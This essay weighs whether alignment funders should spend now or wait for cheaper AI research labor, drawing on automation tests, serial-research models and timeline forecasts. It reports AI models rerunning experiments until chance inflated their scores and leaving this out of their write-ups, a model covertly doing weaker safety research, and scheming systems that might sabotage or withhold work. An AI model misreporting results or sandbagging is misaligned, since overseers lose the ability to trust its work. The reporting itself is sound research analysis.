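*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test run by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model that had already been through its initial training, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, but neither model had seen the paper.

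On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still couldn't match SDPO. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments with negative results.

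The test covers only one invention, and the models might have done better on another. Still, 15% of an advance doesn't give a funder a cheaper substitute for the whole. If the remaining 85% needs an idea that the model doesn't have, a lower price per hour won't supply it. A better model might, but a funder who waits for one is betting on future capabilities rather than falling prices.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to alignment work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it is suited to. Each agent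 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, almost without help. Most of the twelve collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the agents lacked judgment about which experiments would settle the question. They proposed hypotheses much like those the original authors had started with, then dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploring different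 approaches but settled on one after five.

Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. So the price of AI labor wasn't what held them back, and halving it would have changed nothing. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same failures. Two projects are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and stronger models have come out since. But the results fit Africa's forecast that execution would become cheap well before judgment did. (Africa was one of the graders, so this isn't a fully independent test of it.)

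### Cheap labor and results that people can trust

Someone also has to check whether cheap research is correct. In Epoch AI's test, both models reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of having AI do it.

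The worked example assumed that checking would still cost $10,000 after three years. If AI-written work takes three times as much checking, the result then costs $58,750 instead of $38,750, and a dollar buys only 1.7 times as much as today. With a 20% yearly chance of being too late, the expected gain drops from 1.32 to 0.87, which makes waiting three years worse than spending now. If checking costs the same as before but only half of the results are usable, each usable one costs $77,500 and the expected gain is 0.66. Relatively small changes in how far people can trust the work can therefore make waiting the worse choice, even when the price of labor falls eightfold.

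The problem could be worse in alignment than in other fields, because OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it.

AI systems could do some of the checking. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents submit drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. It would be a very cheap filter if it could also recognize good work, but both of the agents' papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the copy was judging quality or would have rejected anything. The agents also used the criticism poorly. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and they gave too much weight to praise from the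 most lenient reviewer.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides more direct evidence about judgment in this field. It tests whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better, using 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and about 50% for guessing. The model's advantage over guessing was therefore a little over a third of the estimated human advantage. Agreeing with experienced researchers isn't the same as being right, but a funder who let AI systems choose which projects to run would be giving up a good deal of judgment to save a small part of the budget, because choosing a project costs far less than carrying it out.

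Some alignment research is harder to check than the rest. Carlsmith distinguishes work that aims to improve a number, ordinary science with experiments or proofs, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Research on making AI models more capable includes a lot of the first kind. He thinks much of alignment research is ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He is less hopeful about conceptual questions, on which human experts often disagree. He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else.

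He adds that all of this gets harder if the AI systems are scheming, meaning that they deliberately work against the people who use them. They might then sabotage research or withhold good work they could do, so people would need stricter checks. Even a reliable way to tell good research from bad wouldn't make the systems produce the work they were withholding.

The cost of usable alignment research is therefore falling at different rates for different kinds of work. A lab with a large batch of well-specified experiments, where a wrong answer would be easy to spot, has a good case for waiting a year to run them. The case is much weaker for conceptual work, because most of its cost now is paying people to think, and that would still be a large part of its cost later. Delaying conceptual work could also leave fewer people able to judge what the cheap labor produces, though how much early work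 builds that ability depends on the research.

### How fast will the price fall?

The price of AI research labor depends on how quickly the models improve, and AI systems now help develop their successors. If this speeds up progress, the price could fall much faster than it has so far, but the evidence from the leading labs is mixed.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That evidence alone gives funders no reason to expect the price of AI research labor to fall faster than it has so far.

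The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview from the end of November in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different view. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term covers systems that help scientists design, train and debug new models, not systems that improve themselves without people. Both statements could be true if this help has become important without yet raising the overall rate of progress, or if the situation changed during the autumn.

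The effect appears larger at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week study of the company by METR, which reviewed data on its models, computing and staff and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks put the pace between 1.1 and 2.9 times what it was, and including models from other labs lowers the estimate to 1.4.

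Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) takes the lack of an obvious bottleneck to mean that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

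Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't clearly favor waiting. Faster progress lowers the price of labor sooner, but it also brings the deadline closer. If everything happens twice as fast in the worked example with a 20% yearly chance of being too late, labor halves in price every six months and the yearly chance of being too late rises to 36%. The best wait shrinks from two years to one, and the expected gain stays at 1.35.

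The two rates can change independently, though. Most of the evidence of acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers, which are more common in capabilities research than in alignment research. If capabilities research speeds up and alignment research doesn't, the yearly chance of being too late rises to 36% while the price of alignment labor still takes a year to halve. A one-year wait then has an expected gain of 0.98, and longer waits have lower expected gains.

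## Which research gains from being done early?

The worked example for waiting left out the value of groundwork, which is the early research, tools, institutions and training that make later research more productive. If research requires many steps in order, hiring more people later can't make up for a late start. Early work can also give AI researchers a developed research direction to continue. Some organizations and methods, such as an outside auditor that labs trust enough to let into their systems, need years to become useful.

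### Research that has to happen in order

Ord's point about serial depth concerns research whose steps must be done in order. Adding workers shortens such research only a little. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, used the idea to argue against researchers who justify speeding up AI development by saying that their work helps alignment even more.

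Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of them are in five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and adding people doesn't shorten a chain. Forty researchers would need 25 years, with four working through the chains while the other 36 complete the smaller pieces. Four thousand researchers would also need 25 years, because the chains take that long. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the chains, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

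Soares thinks the serial part is mostly theory, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimization. In his reading of history, technical fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation has learned enough from them to see the problem and is young enough to find a different approach. He gives mathematical analysis and quantum physics as examples. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people join at the end. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

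The 25 years is an assumption of the toy model, though, and the historical examples all come from theoretical fields. One commenter objected that engineering is much easier to do in parallel, citing wartime's rapid technological progress. Another answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers become useful once somebody has worked that out.

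Alignment may not need a complete theory either. A third commenter suggested that developers could get by with methods good enough for the next model, which would then help them find methods for the one after. The steps must still happen in order, but each takes as long as the gap between two models, rather than a generation of scientists. This approach also depends on developers holding a model back when the methods for it aren't ready.

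Shorter timelines have changed what Soares's argument supports. A 25-year chain of serial research that starts now ends in 2051, 13 years after Ord's median of 2038. If the chains are that long and only people can work through them, starting today helps only if AGI arrives after they are finished. For anyone who expects AGI sooner, the value of early serial work depends on whether AI systems can finish what people start.

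### Can AI systems shorten the chain?

Running a thousand copies of a model doesn't shorten a chain of research steps any more than hiring a thousand people does. A model that thinks faster than a person can shorten it, if the model's steps are as good. Suppose that suitable AI systems arrive in three years and think ten times as fast as people. They would do 25 years' worth of pure human thought in two and a half years and finish five and a half years from now. If people worked on the chain for the first three years, the AI systems would have 22 years' worth left, and the result would arrive less than four months sooner.

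Now suppose that only 20 of the 25 years are thinking and the other five are waiting that nobody can speed up. The finishing date depends heavily on what people do before the AI systems arrive:

| What people do in the first three years | Thinking left for AI systems | Waiting left | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 years | 5 years | 10.0 years |
| Three years of the thinking | 1.7 years | 5 years | 9.7 years |
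| Three years of the waiting | 2.0 years | 2 years | 7.0 years |

If the AI systems were a hundred times as fast as people instead of ten, the first row would fall only to 8.2 years. In general, when AI systems think k times as fast as people, a year of thinking done early saves 1/k of a year, while a year of waiting done early saves a whole year. (This assumes that the waiting can start before the thinking is complete, which isn't always true. Someone has to design an experiment before running it.)

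Some experiments have to run for a long time because the effects they study take that long to appear. A developer can put a model through a simulated year of office work in a few days, but finding out whether the people who supervise it grow careless after a year takes a year of observation. When computing power is the limit, a lab can often shorten the experiment by using more chips.

Institutions are slow for other reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligence, AI far smarter than people, wouldn't necessarily speed this up much. Decision-makers also need time to learn the background, and replacing a politician or chief executive can take months or years. The need for trust is probably another reason. An auditor can write its procedures in a week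 with AI help, but AI can't shorten the wait for a lab that wants to see how the auditor handles confidential information over several years.

The factor of ten also assumes that AI systems can do the thinking well. If the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had thought ten times as fast, they would only have produced the same rejected papers sooner. New models appear every few months, so they might play the part of a new generation of scientists in Soares's account of progress, but they learn from what the old generation wrote and may pick up its mistakes. If people still have to supply the new concepts, a year of thinking done early saves a whole year after all.

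### Giving AI researchers a direction to continue

The 2025 forum post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that early theory can be valuable even if people don't finish it. When AI systems become able to do alignment research, someone will have to decide what they work on. People can give better instructions about a direction that researchers have already developed. Otherwise, they must rely more on the AI's own judgment. So an agenda that would take people decades to complete can still be useful as a prompt, even if AGI is close. The post applies this mainly to decision theory and agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. Work on understanding the inside of language models, or on limiting the harm a misaligned model could do, is more likely to be useful in the short term anyway.

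*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* describes how a lab could build an AGI and ask it to "solve alignment", a request so abstract that the AGI might solve something else. A more specific version of the problem would give the AGI more information about what the lab wants.

This makes early theory a case of the multiplicative view and suggests that some parts of a theory are more useful to hand over than others. Models in *TasteVal* seemed to do much worse without a score, so a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right could help an AI researcher more than a partial answer would. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* reached a similar view without this evidence, saying that the most important things to prepare are a framework for verifying an approach and information about whether it will ultimately work.

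Another commenter replied that AI agents will take up a research direction only if the people in charge of them respect it, or if those people let the agents choose and the agents come to value it. If lab leaders think decision theory is a waste of time, the preparation will probably have been for nothing. The commenter concluded that researchers with long-term ideas should build their credibility and develop a widely accepted explanation of how the research would help. The commenter also advised them to build good relations with AI companies, which may want to hire experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and to put off engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap.

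A third person thought this overstated the importance of lab leaders. Several companies have enough computing to run the best models, and if just one keeps selling access, researchers can direct those models themselves. They would need skill at using AI researchers more than permission. Others doubted that access would last. Companies might stop selling their most capable models because of lawsuits over cyberattacks, or because using the models themselves had become more profitable. And if progress accelerates enough, a model 90 days behind the best could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

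How much the disagreement matters probably depends on the cost of experiments. A decision theorist needs little computing power beyond the model itself and can use any commercially available model. Someone comparing training methods on a very large model needs a lab's chips, so the lab has to care about the research. Persuading the lab's leaders may also not be enough if the models hold back on safety research, as one of OpenAI's did.

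### Why later work may be worth more

In a 2023 LessWrong comment, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, estimated that most of the safety community's work was worth at most a tenth as much as work done closer to catastrophe. He expected safety research to become far more useful as the risks became immediate, and investment in safety to grow greatly. He added that the average gap was smaller, which would make sense if a few early projects were unusually valuable. For example, if nine out of ten early projects are each worth a twentieth of a late one and the other is worth two late ones, the average early project is worth about a quarter of a late one.

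Christiano asked whether faster AI progress in the past had done harm. If it takes away a year now but adds half a year later, when years are twice as valuable, the two effects cancel out. But in Soares's toy model, if AGI is 25 years and three months away, the same change leaves 24 years and nine months, which is too little time for any of the research chains to finish.

For a donor, a tenfold difference in value would be a strong reason to save. If we ignore investment returns and prices, it would justify waiting unless the chance of being too late was above 90%. It matters less to a researcher, who can't save this year's labor for 2030. The comment is also nearly four years old. Researchers in 2026 are closer to whatever danger there is and can study far more capable systems, so work done today should be discounted less than Christiano discounted past work.

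Early researchers can also study the wrong systems. A commenter replying to Soares pointed out that the filters in a small image-recognition network trained on handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those in much larger networks trained on photographs mostly make sense. Someone who had spent years on the small networks might have concluded that interpretation was hopeless.

Several readers of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* were skeptical. One guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. This reader argued that theory with no immediate use takes time away from monitoring existing models or working on policy, and that giving AI researchers a wrong theory could entrench the mistake. The reader also suspected that theorists like the argument because it lets them continue their existing work. Another reader thought the plan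 failed because the AI systems meant to continue the research may themselves be misaligned.

The point about opportunity cost seems hard to answer in general. The post gives good reasons to think a half-developed theory is better than nothing, but a researcher choosing how to spend next year needs to know whether working on one is better than the alternatives. Entrenchment is easier to guard against, since researchers can hand over their doubts and failed attempts along with the theory. Misalignment is a problem for any plan to automate alignment research, including waiting for cheap AI labor, so it gives little reason to prefer waiting.

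### What can be left to later AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider when society can leave a problem to an aligned superintelligence, and they give drug discovery as an example of a good candidate. If AI is about to make finding new drugs much faster, someone who searches for them by hand today makes a difference only until the AI arrives and finds far more.

They would still prepare now if the problem may arise before there is AI that can deal with it, or if the chance to influence it may close before then. International rules on autonomous weapons, for instance, are already taking shape and could affect how countries later build up drone armies. Early work is also worthwhile if it makes AI help available sooner or brings it to people who would otherwise go without. A government whose procurement rules keep it from using the best models could start changing those rules today.

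Most of their paper is about problems other than alignment, because solving alignment can't wait for an aligned superintelligence. But less capable AI systems could do much of the alignment work, so the tests still apply. For a particular alignment project, one can ask whether somebody needs the result before AI systems can produce it, and whether work done now would make those systems useful sooner.

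*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) is mainly about making useful AI systems arrive sooner. It suggests collecting data on how good research gets done, including working notes and conversations as well as finished papers, and building tests that grade performance on the tasks people care about. It also recommends persuading companies to reserve computing for automated safety research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think software built around today's models can be worth building if it helps during a critical period, even though it may be obsolete when the next models come out. Even a small speed-up could matter a great deal if it lets a protective ability arrive before the dangerous one it is meant to counter.

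In the example of the 25-year chain of pure thought, three years of human research brought the result forward by less than four months. A dataset that made AI systems good enough for the job four months earlier would do slightly better, and a few people might be able to assemble it in a single season. But other people may assemble it anyway. A commenter on the forum version of the essay argued that most organizations already keep their old drafts and meeting notes, and that gathering them later won't take long. That is probably true of documents that already exist, but nobody can later gather the reasons for a decision if no one wrote them down. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications, while the commenter's figure was closer to 5%, though neither figure comes from a calculation.

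Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also accept that some current work will soon be obsolete, and that people can turn to something else where they can realistically wait and have the work done later with little effort.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, has planned an agenda along these lines on conflict between AI systems that can make binding commitments. Suppose two such systems each lock their successors into demanding 60% of the same resource before either can see what the other has done. The demands can't both be met, and the result may be a damaging fight. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes changes to bargaining strategies that would leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For instance, the two systems might agree that if their demands clash, they will accept the division a fight would have produced,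 without fighting.

Research on such agreements may be worth doing early, even though advanced AI systems will probably be better placed than people to carry them out because they may be able to make more reliable commitments. *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, 2026) identifies two things that could go wrong first. The people or AI systems making early decisions might make commitments that rule these agreements out. They might also make commitments in the wrong order, since a system might need to adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal meant to draw an opponent's threats away from its real goals, before it makes any other bargaining commitment. Both risks are worse if the leading AI companies pay little attention to the subject and AI systems aren't especially good at reasoning about it.

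The agenda DiGiovanni published in April reflects this. It includes tests and datasets for detecting AI behavior that would rule the agreements out, a case to AI companies for keeping the option open, and preparation for automating the research itself. AI systems can carry out the agreements later. This division between early and later work makes sense even to someone who doubts that the subject is important, though the subject's urgency depends on how soon AI systems start making commitments that nobody can undo, which is hard to predict.

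### Sorting three alignment projects

A project is worth doing now if it includes a long wait that AI can't shorten, or if the chance to influence something will pass before AI can help. If AI systems will do most of the work but need people to supply the question, the data or a way of checking the answer, people should prepare those parts now. A project can wait if AI systems will soon do it cheaply, the result will be easy to check and nobody needs it before then.

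Testing an existing lie detector for language models on 200 different models is a good project to leave until later. A researcher can write down exactly what to run, and anyone can check the results by repeating a few of the tests. Many of the 200 models will also be out of date within a year or two, so early results would quickly lose value. But a lab that has to decide this winter whether to rely on the detector should test it on its own model now and leave the other 199 for later.

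Defining deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, is a project to prepare now and finish later. If empirical research helps to automate work on conceptual questions like this one, as Carlsmith hopes, several years of human effort on a full theory might save only a few months. People could instead spend half a year writing down rival definitions, the cases on which they disagree, the reasons earlier attempts failed and what would count as a good answer, then leave AI systems to work out the consequences of each definition. Africa warned that a sudden improvement in verification or reasoning could allow this kind of formalization to be automated too. It would therefore be sensible to write down the cases and failed attempts first, because they would be useful whether or not that happens.

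One study worth starting now would test whether people get worse at catching errors after supervising AI research agents for two years. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* calls for research on how people can interpret and guide the work of agents that may lack judgment, cheat on their tasks or sabotage them. In the two-year study, supervisors would check batches of AI-written research containing known errors, and every few months the researchers would measure how many errors they missed. Much of the other research the paper calls for could move quickly, but this study would take two years even if AI systems wrote the batches and analyzed the data. The agents would change during that time, so the researchers should keep some of the test batches the same throughout to tell a change in the supervisors from a change in the AI.

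If the study starts in January 2027, it ends in December 2028. A lab that hands most of its alignment research to AI systems in early 2029 could use the results to decide how often to rotate supervisors or how many people should check each paper. If the lab waited until 2028 to start the study, it would have only one year of data by the handover. If the handover comes in mid-2027, the lab will have at most six months of data, and would have done better to have the same people check the AI systems' work.

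## How should uncertainty about when AGI arrives affect the timing?

The two-year study of supervisors would be useful if labs hand over their alignment research in 2029, but much less useful if they do so in 2027. Nobody knows the date, so anyone choosing a project this year has to allow for both. A simple rule would be to divide effort among the possible dates in proportion to their probability, but that probably gives the early dates too little.

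### Why early arrival deserves extra effort

If AGI arrives late, people who haven't yet heard of alignment will have had years to work on it, but only the people working now can help if it arrives early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, concluded that preparing for early arrival may deserve more effort than its probability alone suggests. Less total work will be done before an early arrival, so an extra year of research does more good in that case because of diminishing returns.

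The value of an extra researcher-year depends on how fast returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt assumes that people have very little idea how hard the problem is, so their guesses about its difficulty span several powers of ten. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then adds about as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, and the value of one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work the problem will get before somebody needs the solution. An extra year is worth ten times as much when that total is 100 researcher-years as when it is 1,000.

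Suppose the early and late cases need different research, and their probabilities are 30% and 70%. A group has 100 researcher-years to divide between them. If nobody else will work on either, the best split is 30 and 70, the same as the probabilities. But if other people will later put 200 researcher-years into the late case, the group should spend 90 on the early case and 10 on the late one. The combined 300 researcher-years are still split 30% to 70%, but today's group has to supply all of the early share.

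Cotton-Barratt's first model compares S, in which AI arrives within 20 years, with L, in which it takes 20 to 70 years. The value of an extra unit of work on S, relative to one on L, is

p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total relevant work each case will get. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford guessed all three ratios. Their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. So although they thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, their guesses imply that a unit of work on it is more than three times as valuable.

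That model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that work always attracts more work, so that raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. The ratio becomes

p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

where h is the work people have already done on each case. The median guess for the second term was 3, which gives 0.66 and makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable.

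Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and drew only a weak conclusion in favor of more work on early arrival. The guesses varied too much to support a stronger one. Guesses for r(L)/r(S) ranged from 1.4 to 30, and that range alone moves the first model's answer from about 0.5 to about 10. The guesses are also out of date, since "within 20 years" meant by 2035, which is only three years before Ord's current median.

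### Spending now or saving for the late case

The same reasoning applies to a donor who is choosing between spending and saving. Suppose AGI arrives in 3 years with probability 30% and in 15 years with probability 70%. A unit of effort spent now helps in both cases. A saved unit misses the early case, but by the late one it has grown to m units. If effort matters k times as much in the early case as in the late one, spending now is worth 0.3k + 0.7 and saving is worth 0.7m. Saving wins only when

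m > 1 + 3k/7

If effort matters equally in both cases, m must exceed 1.43. If it matters three times as much in the early case, m must exceed 2.29. Money that grows at 5% a year for 15 years multiplies by about 2.1, which exceeds 1.43 but not 2.29.

This assumes that today's work keeps its full value for 15 years. If half of it goes out of date, both thresholds fall by 0.5, to 0.93 and 1.79, and the 5% return is enough to exceed both.

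Cheap AI research labor could make m much larger, but it would also raise k. Everyone can buy the cheap labor, so the late case gets more research in total and each unit adds less to the chance of success. Suppose funders will spend $100 million in the early case and $300 million in the late one, when a dollar buys ten times as much research as it does today. Because every dollar spent in the late case buys ten times as much, a saved dollar still adds only one part in 300 million to the total. A dollar spent now adds one part in 100 million to the early total. On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, spending now is better however cheap the labor becomes, because 0.3/100 is larger than 0.7/300. Investment returns do help the saver, because they increase her share of the total. With 15 years of growth at 5%, saving is better unless the others spend more than about $470 million in the late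 case.

For some people k is close to zero. A program that takes four years to turn students into researchers can't help if AGI arrives in three, so the people who run it can ignore the early case. A safety researcher inside a lab might need only months to change how the lab tests its next model, so k could be large for her. She and the people running the program could therefore be right to make different choices even if they agree about timelines.

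### How much can people change under each timeline?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares what people could achieve if AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very fast AI progress, calls this potential impact "leverage" and assesses it separately from how likely each date is.

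Several things give people more leverage if AGI arrives in 2027. Few others are working on the problem, and the risk of an AI takeover is higher, so there is more risk to reduce. People who worry about safety also have close ties to the leading companies. They would probably have less influence over a government project or Chinese companies, which are more likely to be in the lead by 2045.

If AGI arrives later, people will have more time to work out what would help and more resources to do it with. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued for the eight years from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow by a factor of 2.1 to 6. Progress after full automation would probably also be slower, giving people more time to use AI systems for safety research while they still control them.

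Forethought also considers how good the future would be if nobody lost control of AI, which the two-scenario example leaves out. If AGI arrives in 2027, a sudden jump in capabilities could let a handful of people seize power. If it arrives in 2045, authoritarian governments are likely to control more of the future. By rough estimates, a future without an AI takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if AGI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 55% to 90% more than if it arrives in 2045. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

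Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, and should focus on short timelines. Funders should focus on AGI arriving closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to build organizations or train people. For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favors focusing on timelines longer than ten years, since this work helps only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which is more likely if AGI arrives later.

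The estimates behind this are fragile. Two people made them, and for the 2027 case one put the chance that people with good enough values would end up with power at 57% and the other at 16%. Their ratios between dates were closer, but Forethought admits that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. The advice to funders depends less on these numbers than on how quickly anyone can turn money into research. That advice has also become stronger since January, because the end of 2027 is now about 13 months away.

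### Ord's case for a portfolio

Ord thinks nearly everyone should have broad timelines, although people usually debate whether timelines are short or long. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100 years. He argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and that many of them are very unsure themselves. In March, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for his short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, but he also saw a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away.

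Ord wants society to hedge against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability alone warrants, since that is when people will be least prepared. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk already do this and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried instead that the field would do too little about early arrival, because few people would want to spend twenty years preparing for something that probably wouldn't happen and would make their work look like a waste of time. Both may have been right when they wrote, because short timelines have become much more respectable since 2015.

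If AI arrives late, it will arrive in a different world. Ord points out that by 2035, today's leading AI companies may have collapsed, China may have overtaken the West in chips, and high unemployment may have changed what regulation voters will accept. People who warned of AI risk may have lost credibility because so little had happened. He concludes that work aimed at late arrival should rely less on the details of today's world and on the people currently in charge. This favors saving money, because its owner can wait until 2035 to decide how to spend it, while a researcher who has spent nine years becoming an expert on one company's systems has less choice.

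No single person can prepare for the whole range, so Ord recommends thinking about the community's combined portfolio of work. Some people would prepare for AI that arrives in two years, while others would found research fields or train students. Diminishing returns support this even if everyone agrees on the probabilities, because the thousandth person to prepare for 2028 probably adds less than the first to prepare for 2038. When the option that seems best for someone before considering timing would take five to ten years to pay off, Ord guesses that it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that the payoff comes too late.

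### Forecasts from 2026

A research portfolio has to cover a very wide range of possible AGI arrival dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

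The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed its panel in April and May, gives much later dates. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, was 2047.

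The difference in definitions can't explain much of the gap, since the survey doesn't require AI to beat the very best people. But the survey predates METR's report on Anthropic, which was the biggest single influence on the November forecast. Forecasters who give later dates also have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

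Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the November forecast because METR had studied only how far AI is automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt that AI will then become superhuman in other fields, where it may lack the data, and Tadepalli saw nothing in METR's report that should change their minds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, drew a similar distinction. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but has moved only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion afterward, partly because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

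For alignment research, the automation of AI research may be the more important date. Labs would then probably start to rely on AI systems for alignment as well, and human researchers would have little time left to influence how they do it. Doubts about the later step to superintelligence don't make that date less urgent. Tadepalli also objects that extra computing for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration METR found, which might make it less urgent.

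In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, but equally bad if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. By these criteria, saving every dollar until 2035 would be a bad plan, and so would spending every dollar by next December.

### What waiting teaches

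People will probably know more about timelines later, which is one argument for waiting. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of the year he had corrected this, and his forecasts became more accurate.

But a few years without AGI may resolve less of the uncertainty than people hope. In the two-scenario example, we would know after three years without AGI that it was coming late, though we would have lost the chance to help in the early case. With a broad distribution, we wouldn't know even that. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2038. If it hasn't arrived by 2031, the chance that it arrives in the next seven years is 30/80, or about 38%. Someone who waited five years to find out whether timelines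 were short would still be very unsure.

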